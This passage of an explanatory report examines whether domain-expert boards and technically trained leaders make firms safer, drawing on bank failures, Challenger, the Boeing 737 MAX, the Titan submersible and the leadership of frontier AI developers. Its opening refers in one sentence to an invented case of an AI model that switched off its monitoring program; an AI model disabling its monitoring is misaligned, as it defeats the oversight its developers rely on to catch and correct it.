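If a chief executive mishandles a warning, the board of directors can still step in. Boards appoint and dismiss chief executives, demand information from them, and limit what they may do without permission. In the invented case of the model that switched off its monitoring program, the board might have ruled months earlier that the firm may not release a model while such a result is unexplained. The chief executive could have argued against the rule on the Thursday but couldn't have ignored it.

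Directors work part-time and get most of their information from the managers they oversee. Nili and Shapira (2023) argue in *Expert Directors* that independence from management is therefore not enough, because an independent director may still not know what to ask or how to judge the answers. One interviewee said a director who knows the subject can assess a situation without relying on managers' slides. They also cite research in which companies performed worse when their directors' expertise didn't match the risks they faced.

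This suggests filling boards with domain expert directors, meaning people whose main careers were in the firm's own industry. Banks are a good test of this idea because there are thousands of them and a bank failure is much harder to hide than a faulty product.

### Bankers on the boards of small banks

Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016), in *When experts become liabilities*, followed 1,307 local US banks from 1996 to 2012, a period that included two recessions. Their own summary in LSE Business Review, *Experts on corporate boards* (2016), reports no clear relationship across all the banks between the share of bankers on the board and the bank's survival. But among banks facing a lot of uncertainty, those with more bankers on the board were more likely to fail. They looked at three sources of uncertainty: rapid growth in assets, lending in unusual markets with atypical clients, and intense local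 competition. IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016) gives real estate and construction loans as examples of the riskier lending, and adds that the board's makeup generally made no difference to banks that stayed on a steady, low-risk course.

A large effect among banks facing high uncertainty can nearly disappear when averaged across all banks. In an invented example, 1,000 banks are split evenly between boards with few bankers and boards with many, and a tenth of each group faces high uncertainty.

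| | Few bankers on the board | Many bankers on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Steady banks | 450 banks, 9 failures (2%) | 450 banks, 9 failures (2%) |
| Uncertain banks | 50 banks, 3 failures (6%) | 50 banks, 6 failures (12%) |
| All banks | 500 banks, 12 failures (2.4%) | 500 banks, 15 failures (3%) |

Having many bankers on the board doubles the risk of failure for banks facing uncertainty, but it adds only three failures across all the banks, a difference that chance could easily produce. A study of expertise at AI firms could miss an effect for the same reason if it combined calm periods with turbulent ones.

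Boards with many bankers might also do badly because their members are too alike. Almandoz and Tilcsik distinguish this from the effect of the bankers themselves. They compare a board of five bankers, three lawyers and two physicians with one of two bankers, five lawyers and three physicians. A common measure of diversity is the chance that two directors picked at random have different professions (allowing the same director to be picked twice). For the first board this is

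1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.62

and the second board has the same score, because it has the same three proportions in a different order. The two boards are equally diverse, but the first has far more bankers. The link with failure remained after Almandoz and Tilcsik adjusted for professional diversity.

The study also adjusted for some banks being more inclined than others to fill their boards with bankers. This reduces the matching problem but can't remove it, since a bank may recruit bankers because it already plans to make difficult loans. Boards also partly choose how fast their banks grow. A higher failure rate during rapid growth could mean that bankers handle such growth badly or that they approve a more dangerous kind of growth.

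### Why might more bankers make things worse?

Almandoz and Tilcsik propose three mechanisms: cognitive entrenchment (experts' loss of flexibility), overconfidence, and a lack of disagreement. They measured who sat on the boards, what conditions the banks faced and which banks failed, but they inferred the mechanisms from earlier research and from interviews with 73 bank chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. Because they also used exploratory interviews to form their predictions, the interviews aren't a separate test of those predictions.

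The interviews do make the mechanisms believable. On entrenchment, interviewees described the "baggage" that directors bring from earlier banking jobs. On overconfidence, Almandoz and Tilcsik found that expert directors strongly believed that "almost every deal is doable". One chief executive thought a board with many bankers would "reach for loans a little bit more", while people from other professions were more cautious. According to IESE, directors who weren't bankers might ask for a fuller explanation before agreeing to a loan, while experts who felt pressure to live up to their reputation might hide gaps in their knowledge.

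On a board full of experts, the other directors seem to disagree less because they defer to the experts. One chief executive said where everyone respects each other's ego, directors "won't really call each other out". Another, whose board had few bankers, said nobody was afraid to object, because there was no "massive banking experience" to offend.

Some arithmetic shows how much deference to experts could matter. Suppose a board has ten directors, and each has an independent 20% chance of questioning a bad loan. The chance that at least one questions it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Now replace two of them with bankers who are twice as likely to question it. If the other eight keep asking questions, the chance rises to 94%. If they leave the matter to the bankers, it falls to 1 − 0.6², or 64%. This board knows more about banking than the original one, but it is much more likely to approve the loan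 without question because eight of its directors have stopped asking.

If deference is the main problem, a board could keep its experts and change how it runs meetings, for example by having the other directors speak first. If overconfidence is the main problem, such a change would help less, because the experts would still argue for the loan and might still win.

Almandoz and Tilcsik advise balancing domain experts with people from other professions, especially when the firm faces a lot of uncertainty. They don't recommend keeping bankers off bank boards. Most boards in their sample had at least two bankers among about ten directors, so the study provides little evidence about boards without any.

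### Financial experts before the 2008 crisis

Others have blamed bank failures on too little expertise, as several commentators did after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, *Boards of Banks*, 2025). In 2007, the year before it failed, the investment bank Lehman Brothers had only one director with banking experience, and its board included people with backgrounds in theater and broadcasting.

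These cases are less telling than they look. Ferreira and colleagues collected the careers of 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks around the world between 2000 and 2020. They counted outside directors, meaning those who are not also managers of the bank, as having banking experience if they had ever held a managerial job at any bank. The typical board had one such person among seven outside directors. Lehman's board was therefore not very unusual, and most banks with similar boards didn't collapse. (In 2020 the share was 17% at US banks and 24% elsewhere.)

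Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, compared US banks before and during the financial crisis. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis, when they performed slightly better, and did much worse during it. A working-paper version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), describes the sample as 193 to 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. The results came mainly from the larger institutions. The link between expertise and poor share returns in the crisis disappeared in the full sample after adjusting for factors such as real estate loans and reliance on deposits, but it remained among the large institutions.

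Large banks with more experts had lower capital ratios, which roughly means that shareholders' money made up a smaller share of their funding, leaving less to absorb losses. Expertise had no link with real estate lending, so the experts don't seem to have steered their banks into property.

Minton and colleagues suggest in a 2011 summary of the research that experts may be comfortable with complex financial products, or may understand very well how shareholders profit from risk. A simple example illustrates the second explanation. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, financed by $92 million in insured deposits and $8 million from shareholders. It makes a bet that is equally likely to gain or lose $10 million. If the bet succeeds, the shareholders' stake is worth $18 million. If it fails, they lose their $8 million and the deposit insurer pays the remaining $2 million. The bet makes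 no money on average, but the shareholders' average gain is $1 million, at the insurer's expense. With $96 million in deposits and $4 million from shareholders, their average gain rises to $3 million.

A director who understands this and feels loyal to the shareholders has a reason to favor more risk and less capital. If so, the experts understood the danger, and their understanding made outsiders less safe. Expertise improves safety only if the expert is trying to protect the people who could be harmed.

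Minton and colleagues did not test either explanation. They also warned against reading their results as causal, because banks that want to take more risk may choose financial experts as directors. Boards changed too little over the period to compare each bank with its own past. But they reported no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp a risky strategy, which removes one version of the matching problem.

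Their definition of an expert was also broad, including accountants, treasurers, finance professors and professional investors as well as people who had worked at financial institutions. Even so, experts made up only 22% to 27% of independent directors on average, and about a quarter of the institutions had none. According to the 2010 version, a study by Fernandes and Fich that measured expertise in years of banking experience got very different results, so the definition may matter a great deal.

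In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) found that the competence of German bank boards had improved only slightly despite new laws, and that public banks lagged behind. They want bank supervisors to measure board competence and publish the results. This proposal is compatible with the American findings, because a board may need some people who understand banking and still be worse off when they dominate it.

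### Is a failed bank like an unsafe product?

Bank failure is a closer measure of harm to outsiders than profit or R&D spending, because depositors or their insurer can lose money and local businesses may lose their lender. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026) argue that the real cause of the 2008 crisis was risk-shifting, in which shareholders, boards and managers together passed risk on to lenders and taxpayers. If so, the conflict that matters for safety is between those who control the firm and those outside it, and a board that faithfully serves shareholders can make that conflict worse.

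But banks differ in important ways. A bank can harm its customers for years, for example by selling them bad investments, and stay in business. It can also fail mostly at its shareholders' expense. In their 2010 paper, Minton and colleagues found that banks with more financial experts were no more likely to receive money from TARP, the US government's bailout program. Receiving TARP money is about the closest these studies come to measuring a cost to taxpayers, but it's a crude measure because some fairly sound banks took the money too.

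Failure also hurts the people who run the bank, so they have strong reasons to avoid it. If expert directors misjudge risks to their own firm, they may be even less careful about risks that fall mainly on strangers. On the other hand, a loan officer can learn from the loans that go bad every year, whereas an AI firm may have no serious accidents to learn from until it has a very large one.

Frontier AI firms grow fast, compete hard and sell an unfamiliar product. These traits are close to the three conditions under which Almandoz and Tilcsik found expert-heavy boards to be dangerous, so such boards may be dangerous at AI firms too. But the directors interviewed for that study described decisions about particular loans. An AI firm's board is more likely to set general rules, and nobody has tested whether expert-heavy boards have the same problems in that role.

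### Putting safety knowledge on the board

In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had treated falling rates of personal injury as a sign that its refineries were safe. Those rates mostly reflect accidents such as slips and falls, and are a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. The panel recommended that BP's board monitor process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases) and appoint an independent expert to report to it on progress. In 2012 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published guidance for leaders of hazardous industries that also stressed competence and good information.

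The Texas City case shows why a board needs both expertise and the right information. A director who knew refineries well might have asked for different figures, but any director who saw only injury rates would have seen steady improvement. BP appointed an independent expert, though only for its US refineries. That role did not cover the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, where an explosion killed 11 people in 2010.

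Boeing faced legal pressure to change who sat on its board. After two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people, pension funds that owned Boeing shares brought a derivative suit on the company's behalf, accusing the directors of failing in their duty of oversight (Shapira and Nili, *Specialist Directors*, 2024). In September 2021 a Delaware court let the case proceed, on the theory that the board hadn't done enough to monitor, prevent and respond to fatal safety problems. The directors settled soon afterward, so the court never decided whether the accusation was true.

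The settlement of about $237 million was by far the largest in a case of this kind. Boeing also promised to appoint a new director with expertise in airplane safety, and to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety oversight. An aviation executive who had spent a career in sales could apparently count toward the three, so the promise didn't guarantee a board with much engineering expertise.

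It's unclear whether such appointments prevent accidents. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, but one incident at one company shows little about what the new directors achieved, especially since nobody knows what would have happened without them. Nili and Shapira leave the effect of safety directors on large accidents to future research, and say there may not be enough data for a proper test for some years.

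### Experts in name only

Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, listed nine directors as safety experts in 2016 and 180 in 2022, according to Nili and Shapira. Over the same period, the share of these companies that published a "skills matrix", a table showing which directors have which kinds of expertise, rose from 14% to 66%.

Much of the apparent growth in expertise may come from the tables in which companies list their directors' skills. Nili and Shapira checked this for cybersecurity, the largest of the new categories. In 2022, 149 companies listed 723 directors as having cybersecurity expertise, and 570 of these listings were new since 2019.

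| Why the listing was new | Directors |
|---|---|
| The company had added cybersecurity to its table | 348 |
| The director had not claimed the expertise before | 23 |
| The director had joined the board since 2019 | 199 |

Only about a third of the new listings came from new directors. Nili and Shapira read the directors' official biographies and found that only 275 of the 723 described the director as a cybersecurity expert. The rest may know something about the subject, but it was probably not central to their careers. At one company, three directors gained their expertise by attending a training program. Some people sat on the boards of two companies, only one of which considered them experts in a given subject.

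This would also weaken any study that relied on the tables. Suppose real safety experts prevent 30% of accidents, directors who are experts in name only prevent none, and 38% of listed experts are real, the same proportion as in cybersecurity. Companies with one listed expert would then average about 11% fewer accidents than companies with none, and a researcher could easily miss the difference or conclude that expertise hardly matters.

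Real experts may also fail to use what they know. Couchoux (2024), in *Why do some organizations' boards fail?*, interviewed directors of Canadian public companies and found that some didn't feel like experts, despite their résumés, and let colleagues take the lead. Directors often put good relations ahead of asking challenging questions. The time they spent preparing for a meeting ranged from a few hours to days.

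Adding an expert can even make other directors less careful about the expert's subject. Nili and Shapira call this authority bias, and their interviewees often raised it without prompting, usually about cybersecurity. Nili and Shapira also cite a management professor's view that it contributed to the collapse of Enron, an energy company that hid its losses through accounting fraud. Several of Enron's directors were financially sophisticated, which seems to have encouraged the others to defer to them. The bankers gave Almandoz and Tilcsik a very similar account, though in both cases the evidence is people's recollections rather than measurements.

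US regulators have become more hesitant about requiring such expertise. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, proposed that companies disclose which directors had cybersecurity expertise. It dropped the idea the next year after many critical comments, and accepted that directors with broad risk-management skills often oversee technical matters well. Nili and Shapira approve of the decision, and point out that the original proposal cited no academic study on whether cybersecurity experts improve boards.

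They are more hopeful about Boeing, because airplane safety is so central to its business that the board is likely to draw on a safety expert's knowledge often. A climate expert at a software company might rarely have anything to contribute. By that reasoning, a director who knows how to test AI models for dangerous behavior could be useful at a frontier AI firm, if the board sees results like the three odd runs before the release and the other directors keep asking about them.

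## What do engineering disasters show about technical leaders and ignored warnings?

Counts of recalls and bank failures don't show how leaders respond to warnings. Accident investigators can often reconstruct this from company emails and managers' sworn testimony. Official reports on the space shuttle Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and the submersible Titan all describe organizations where technically trained people were in charge and work went ahead after someone raised a concern.

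### The Challenger launch

The shuttle took off with the help of two booster rockets, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments against hot gas. On January 27, 1986, the day before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at liftoff would be about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and on that flight a lot of soot had blown past some of them. The engineers feared that colder rubber would be too stiff to seal in time. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using cold O-rings to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

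The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs that evening's telephone conference between Thiokol and NASA. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, that the shuttle had flown 24 times without one, and that with one it might not fly until April. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was "appalled", but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

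Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through their photographs and sketches again, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior manager in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch. They reasoned that the temperature evidence was inconclusive, since soot had also blown past an O-ring at 75°F, and that O-rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

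The managers who shaped the decision to launch Challenger had trained as engineers, so it is hard to blame the decision on a failure to understand rockets. Lund ran engineering at Thiokol, and Hardy helped run it at Marshall. The managers spent more than two hours discussing test data. None of them was a chief executive, so the case is about technical managers in general.

Lund's change of mind is the most informative part, because he learned almost nothing new during the break. He told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Suppose Lund thought there was a 20% chance that the joint would fail. That estimate would rule out recommending a launch if he had to show that the risk was below 1%, but it wouldn't let him recommend a delay if he had to show that the risk was above 90%. More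 expertise would therefore have helped only if it had produced proof.

Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to pass the warning to the two levels of management above him, and both men considered the matter settled once Thiokol had changed its recommendation. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the people responsible for the launch would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. In a large organization, a warning can be lost at any level where no one voices, understands, believes or acts on it.

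NASA's managers did act on some concerns. Earlier the same day, they had called off a launch because of crosswinds. The launch rules already set a crosswind limit, so nobody had to persuade them.

### How damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the launch made sense to the people who approved it because of what they had learned to accept over several years. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which people see something depart from what they expected, suffer no harm, and come to treat the departure as normal.

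The designers had expected no hot gas to reach the O-rings. When a booster came back with a damaged ring, engineers studied it, calculated that the ring could lose much more material and still seal, and judged the damage acceptable. That amount of damage became the standard for the next flight. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the process.

The Rogers Commission describes a similar sequence, in which managers failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, then treated it as an acceptable risk. From 1982, NASA listed the joint as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. In July 1985, after more damage, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches, which Mulloy waived for six flights in a row.

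The two accounts differ on blame. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the Commission's view that managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous and failed to inform senior officials. Vaughan thought the managers sincerely believed the joints were safe enough and had mostly followed NASA's own procedures. Her version is more troubling for anyone who hopes that expert leaders will be safer, because this kind of normalization depends on people with the expertise to do the calculations that justify accepting each new level of damage.

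Past success was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if every flight had a 3% chance of disaster, there would be a 48% chance (0.97²⁴) of completing Mulloy's 24 flights without one.

### Did finance replace engineering at Boeing?

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted farther forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, two planes crashed after false readings from that sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

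People inside Boeing had noticed parts of the danger years earlier. In 2012, a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015, an engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. AirInsight (2020), summarizing a US House of Representatives investigation, reports that Boeing addressed such concerns inadequately or dismissed them. The company had assumed that pilots would recognize the problem as a familiar kind of fault and correct it within about four seconds, so a second sensor seemed unnecessary.

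According to a popular account, Boeing made safe planes while engineers ran it, and the MAX was what happened after people who cared about the share price took over. There is real evidence that commercial pressure mattered. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the five main factors in the House report. Boeing was competing with a new Airbus model, and it cut costs and kept to its production schedule. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, urged the head of the 737 program to stop the assembly line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. The line kept running. (Investigators disagree about whether factory faults contributed to the second crash.)

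The committee's full report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), also discusses merging companies and changing cultures. Boeing merged with its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later led Boeing, said openly that he had wanted Boeing to run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. So the culture probably did change, but it is much less clear that the leader's training had anything to do with it.

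| Chief executive | Years | Training | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Allen | 1945–1968 | Law | Decisions to build the 707 and 747 |
| Thornton Wilson | 1969–1986 | Engineering | Decisions to build the 757 and 767 |
| Frank Shrontz | 1986–1996 | Law and business | Decision to build the 777 |
| Philip Condit | 1996–2003 | Engineering | Merger with McDonnell Douglas |
| Harry Stonecipher | 2003–2005 | Physics | Decision to build the 787 |
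| James McNerney | 2005–2015 | Business | Decision to build the 737 MAX |
| Dennis Muilenburg | 2015–2019 | Engineering | MAX enters service; both crashes |

Of five Boeing leaders, only James McNerney, who approved the 737 MAX, fits well with the popular account that the company declined because businesspeople replaced engineers at the top. William Allen, who led Boeing when it committed to the widely admired 747, was a lawyer. Phil Condit, who arranged the merger with McDonnell Douglas that supposedly ruined the company, was an engineer. Harry Stonecipher, who boasted of changing Boeing's culture, had studied physics. Dennis Muilenburg, chief executive during the MAX crashes, had degrees in aerospace engineering and had spent his whole career at Boeing.

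A defender of that account could reply, plausibly, that Muilenburg inherited the plane, the schedule and the culture from McNerney. But if an engineer who takes over such a firm can't change its course, appointing one is not much of a safeguard.

Engineers also made some of the crucial mistakes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers", along with management's lack of transparency and poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The MAX's chief project engineer approved MCAS but told the committee's investigators that he hadn't known it depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. This supports the argument in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Not to Organize In-House Experts* that Boeing's main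 problem was how it organized its experts, rather than a shortage of them. A chief executive's technical training can't make up for a failure to get key information to the people who approve designs.

Muilenburg made his clearest safety decision after the first crash, which killed 189 people. Boeing told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault and began work on new software, but he didn't ask airlines to stop flying the plane. The FAA didn't ground it either, although it had estimated in one analysis that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A second crash killed 157 people less than five months after the first. Muilenburg told Congress that he would have decided differently if he had known what he knew afterwards. He was able to understand the technical problem but still judged that warning pilots would be enough until the software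 was ready.

### Titan

The American company OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 meters down, in a submersible called Titan. In June 2023, Titan imploded, killing its pilot, OceanGate chief executive Stockton Rush, and the four other people aboard. Rush had a degree in aerospace engineering and an MBA, and had worked as a flight test engineer. He made the main part of Titan's hull from carbon fiber, although deep-diving submersibles normally have titanium or steel hulls.

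In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, wrote a critical inspection report on the first version of Titan and asked to see evidence that the hull was sound. GeekWire's *OceanGate whistleblower David Lochridge at Coast Guard hearing* describes him as a veteran submersible pilot. At a meeting OceanGate recorded, Rush told him that checking the structure wasn't everybody's job, just as not everybody at Boeing signs off on the aerodynamics. According to LBC's *OceanGate boss claimed 'No-one is dying under my watch'* (2024), Rush also said he had no desire to die and this was one of the safest things he would ever do.

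OceanGate dismissed Lochridge soon afterwards. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and CBS News reports that OceanGate responded with a lawsuit accusing him of violating a confidentiality agreement. The agency failed to follow up on his complaint, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan* (2025).

Rush probably meant what he said, since he piloted Titan himself and died in it. That sets him apart from a leader who knowingly risks other people's lives. He heard the warning and seems to have understood it, but he didn't believe it. His training gave him a reason to reject it, because he could treat Lochridge as a pilot who had strayed into engineering.

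The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) found that Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, had full control over the company's operations and engineering, and that OceanGate used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising concerns. According to extracts in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*, he also claimed that regulators were not up to his technical level. The board of directors mostly listened to his plans.

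But Rush was hardly an expert on the part that failed. Aerospace engineers often work with carbon fiber, but the air in a plane's cabin pushes outward. At the depth of the Titanic, the water pushes inward with almost 380 times the pressure of the air at sea level. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that OceanGate never checked whether the hull it had built was as strong as its calculations assumed. Normal practice is to put full-scale models through hundreds or even thousands of pressure cycles, but OceanGate tested the final hull four times at a deep-ocean test facility.

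Two one-third scale models of OceanGate's hull had failed at pressures equivalent to 3,000 and 3,300 meters, shallower than the Titanic wreck. The layers of fiber in such small models were unusually wavy, which gave OceanGate and its contractor a technical reason to disregard those results. A layperson might have been more alarmed that both models had failed. OceanGate then changed how it made the hull and built the full-size version without testing any scale models made the new way.

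On July 15, 2022, people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced from its 80th dive. On a dive four days later, a sensor that measured how the hull deformed under pressure gave abnormal readings. When a contractor passed on passengers' worries about the bang, an OceanGate director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked an "explorer mindset", and the company sent her home early. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that OceanGate had misread its sensor data and should have taken Titan out of service immediately after the 80th dive. But the Canadian investigators said that without a thorough inspection they couldn't tell whether the bang and the abnormal readings had the same cause.

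The Canadian report also explains who was supposed to understand such readings. OceanGate's director of engineering at the time, whose qualifications were in electronics and computer science, had taken the job on the understanding that Rush and the chief operating officer would handle the mechanical and materials side. Two earlier directors of engineering had already left, one of them dismissed after disagreements with Rush. A chief executive from finance would have known somebody else had to do this work. Rush's training may have let him think he could do it himself. None of the experiments on advice-taking could have revealed this danger, because the adviser was always present in them.

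### Leaders who did act

Rush had once acted on evidence of danger, at considerable cost. In 2019 Karl Stanley, an experienced submersible operator, heard cracking noises while riding in the first Titan and urged Rush to make more test dives before taking passengers. In an email published in *Extracted emails Mr. Stanley Mr Rush re OceanGate Operations*, Stanley told Rush that nobody else he could have thought of had more relevant experience. OceanGate found damage in the hull that year, scrapped it and built another, and didn't take passengers to the Titanic until 2021.

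Rush therefore gave up one damaged hull and kept diving in the next, with the same training both times. The damage in 2019 was plain once someone had found it, but finding it in 2022 would have meant inferring it from sensor readings or taking the submersible apart, at a time when the company was in financial trouble and had lost much of its technical staff. Even Rush's response in 2019 was limited, since the new hull was another carbon fiber cylinder.

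William LeMessurier is a better example. He headed the firm that designed the steel frame of the Citicorp Center, a 59-story tower in New York that opened in 1977. The next year, after a student asked about the design, he recalculated the effect of winds that hit the building diagonally. He concluded that the kind of storm that struck the city about once every 16 years could bring the tower down if a power cut disabled the device that steadied it.

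LeMessurier could probably have kept quiet, but he told Citicorp about the danger, risking lawsuits and his reputation. Welders worked at night for months to reinforce more than 200 joints, and his insurer paid $2 million toward the cost. He was much less open with the public, which learned of the danger only in 1995, from an article in The New Yorker.

A later analysis by engineers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology suggested that diagonal winds were less of a threat than LeMessurier had thought. He needed his expertise to see a possible problem, but if the analysis is right, he spent a great deal of money and risked his career over something close to a false alarm. His case would then be better evidence that an expert can act conscientiously than that an expert can tell sound warnings from unsound ones.

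### The flights without damage

On the night before the Challenger launch, the discussion of temperature centered on flights that had damaged O-rings. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* mentions an argument by the statistician Edward Tufte that the decision might have been different if Thiokol had shown the results of every flight. The Rogers Commission later made that comparison:

| O-ring temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
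|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 |

Someone who looks only at the flights with damage sees four cold ones and three warm ones, and may conclude that temperature hardly matters. With all the flights included, the rate of damage is 100% in the cold and 15% in the warm. If temperature had no effect, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage is

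(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.0033

or about one in 300.

Accident reports alone can't show whether technical leaders make disasters more or less likely, because they leave out the firms that had no disasters. Suppose that engineers run 700 of the 1,000 firms that do hazardous engineering work, because such firms tend to promote engineers. If 2% of the firms run by engineers have a disaster, and 4% of the others do, there will be 14 disasters under engineers and 12 under other leaders. Most of the 26 accident reports would then describe a firm run by an engineer, even though those firms had half the disaster rate of the others.

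Choosing cases by their outcome also distorts the picture of how leaders treat warnings. Suppose one chief executive acts on 199 of 200 serious warnings and another acts on 150 of 200, and each has an accident because of a warning they ignored. The two accident reports could look almost identical, because each would describe an employee who raised a concern and a boss who dismissed it, and investigators would have no reason to cover the other 199 warnings.

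Boisjoly's warning also looks clearer now than it did that night. When NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Hundreds of other shuttle parts had the same critical rating as the booster joint. If the flight had gone well, his objection might now look like another false alarm.

The disasters therefore can't show whether technical leaders ignore warnings more often than other people do, but a single good case can show that something is possible. Challenger shows that a warning can go unheeded even after it reaches people who can follow the technical argument. Lund and Boisjoly, who were on opposite sides of the final decision, both testified that they had found themselves having to prove the launch was unsafe, which is strong evidence that the burden of proof had been reversed. The records of the repeated waivers also show that managers kept allowing flights with a known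 problem, whatever they privately believed.

Claims about what a leader was thinking are weaker. The Canadian investigators thought that groupthink and confirmation bias probably affected OceanGate, but they inferred this from people's behavior and already knew the outcome. Rush died in the implosion, so they couldn't ask him how he interpreted the readings after the 80th dive.

To compare technical and non-technical managers fairly, researchers need records of individual warnings. NASA's reviews before each flight might provide these, since they would include both concerns that delayed a launch and concerns that managers overruled.

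## Who leads the frontier AI firms, and do researcher-led firms score better on safety?

Researchers run both the firm that independent reviewers rate highest for its safety practices and the one they rate lowest. There are too few firms to tell whether a leader's training makes any difference. Outsiders also can't see how chief executives responded to every internal warning, because the firms don't publish those records.

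### The people in charge

These people led ten major AI developers in 2026:

| Developer | Leader | Training and career | Safety research | Founder? | Who can dismiss the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | Left a computer science degree; start-ups and investing | None known | Yes | The board |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Doctorate in biophysics; led AI research at OpenAI | Co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI accidents | Yes | The board, most of which a trust can elect |
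| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu (Demis Hassabis until August) | Doctorate in computer science; AI research | None known | No | Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet |
| Meta's AI division | Alexandr Wang | Left university; founded the data firm Scale AI | Co-wrote a 2025 paper on AI and national security | No | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Degrees in physics and economics; entrepreneur | None known | Yes | SpaceX's board, though Musk controls SpaceX |
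| Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman | Left a philosophy and theology degree; co-founded DeepMind | Ethics and policy work, not technical research | No | Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | Engineering degrees; ran a hedge fund | None known | Yes | Probably nobody, since Liang controls the firm |
| Z.ai | Zhang Peng | Computer scientist from a Tsinghua University laboratory | None known | Yes | The board |
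| Alibaba Cloud | Eddie Wu | Computer science degree; programmer, then manager | None known | Co-founded Alibaba | Alibaba's board |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch | Doctorate in machine learning; researcher at DeepMind | None known | Yes | The board |

Amodei is the only leader on the list with a substantial record in technical safety research. The other researchers mostly worked on making AI more capable.

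At Google, Meta and Microsoft, the head of AI reports to the parent company's chief executive. Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) reports that Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president under Pichai, without the title of chief executive. Kavukcuoglu has a strong research record, including leading work on Deep Q-Network, a program that learned to play video games, and on WaveNet, which generates speech (Hürriyet Daily News, *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*). But Pichai could overrule a decision by Kavukcuoglu to delay a model. Pichai trained as an engineer, took an MBA and rose through product management, so it isn't clear whether Google's AI work counts as researcher-led.

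### Who oversees safety?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest formal power, because it can halt the release of a model. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has studied how attackers bypass AI models' safeguards. When OpenAI reorganized the committee in 2024, Kolter was its only AI researcher. The other members were a technology executive, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, and a lawyer.

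In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a web page by critics of the company, Christiano and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's 11 directors who don't also sit on the company's board. The other nine have to serve both the nonprofit's mission and the company's investors. The board can dismiss Altman, as it did in 2023, although he returned within days.

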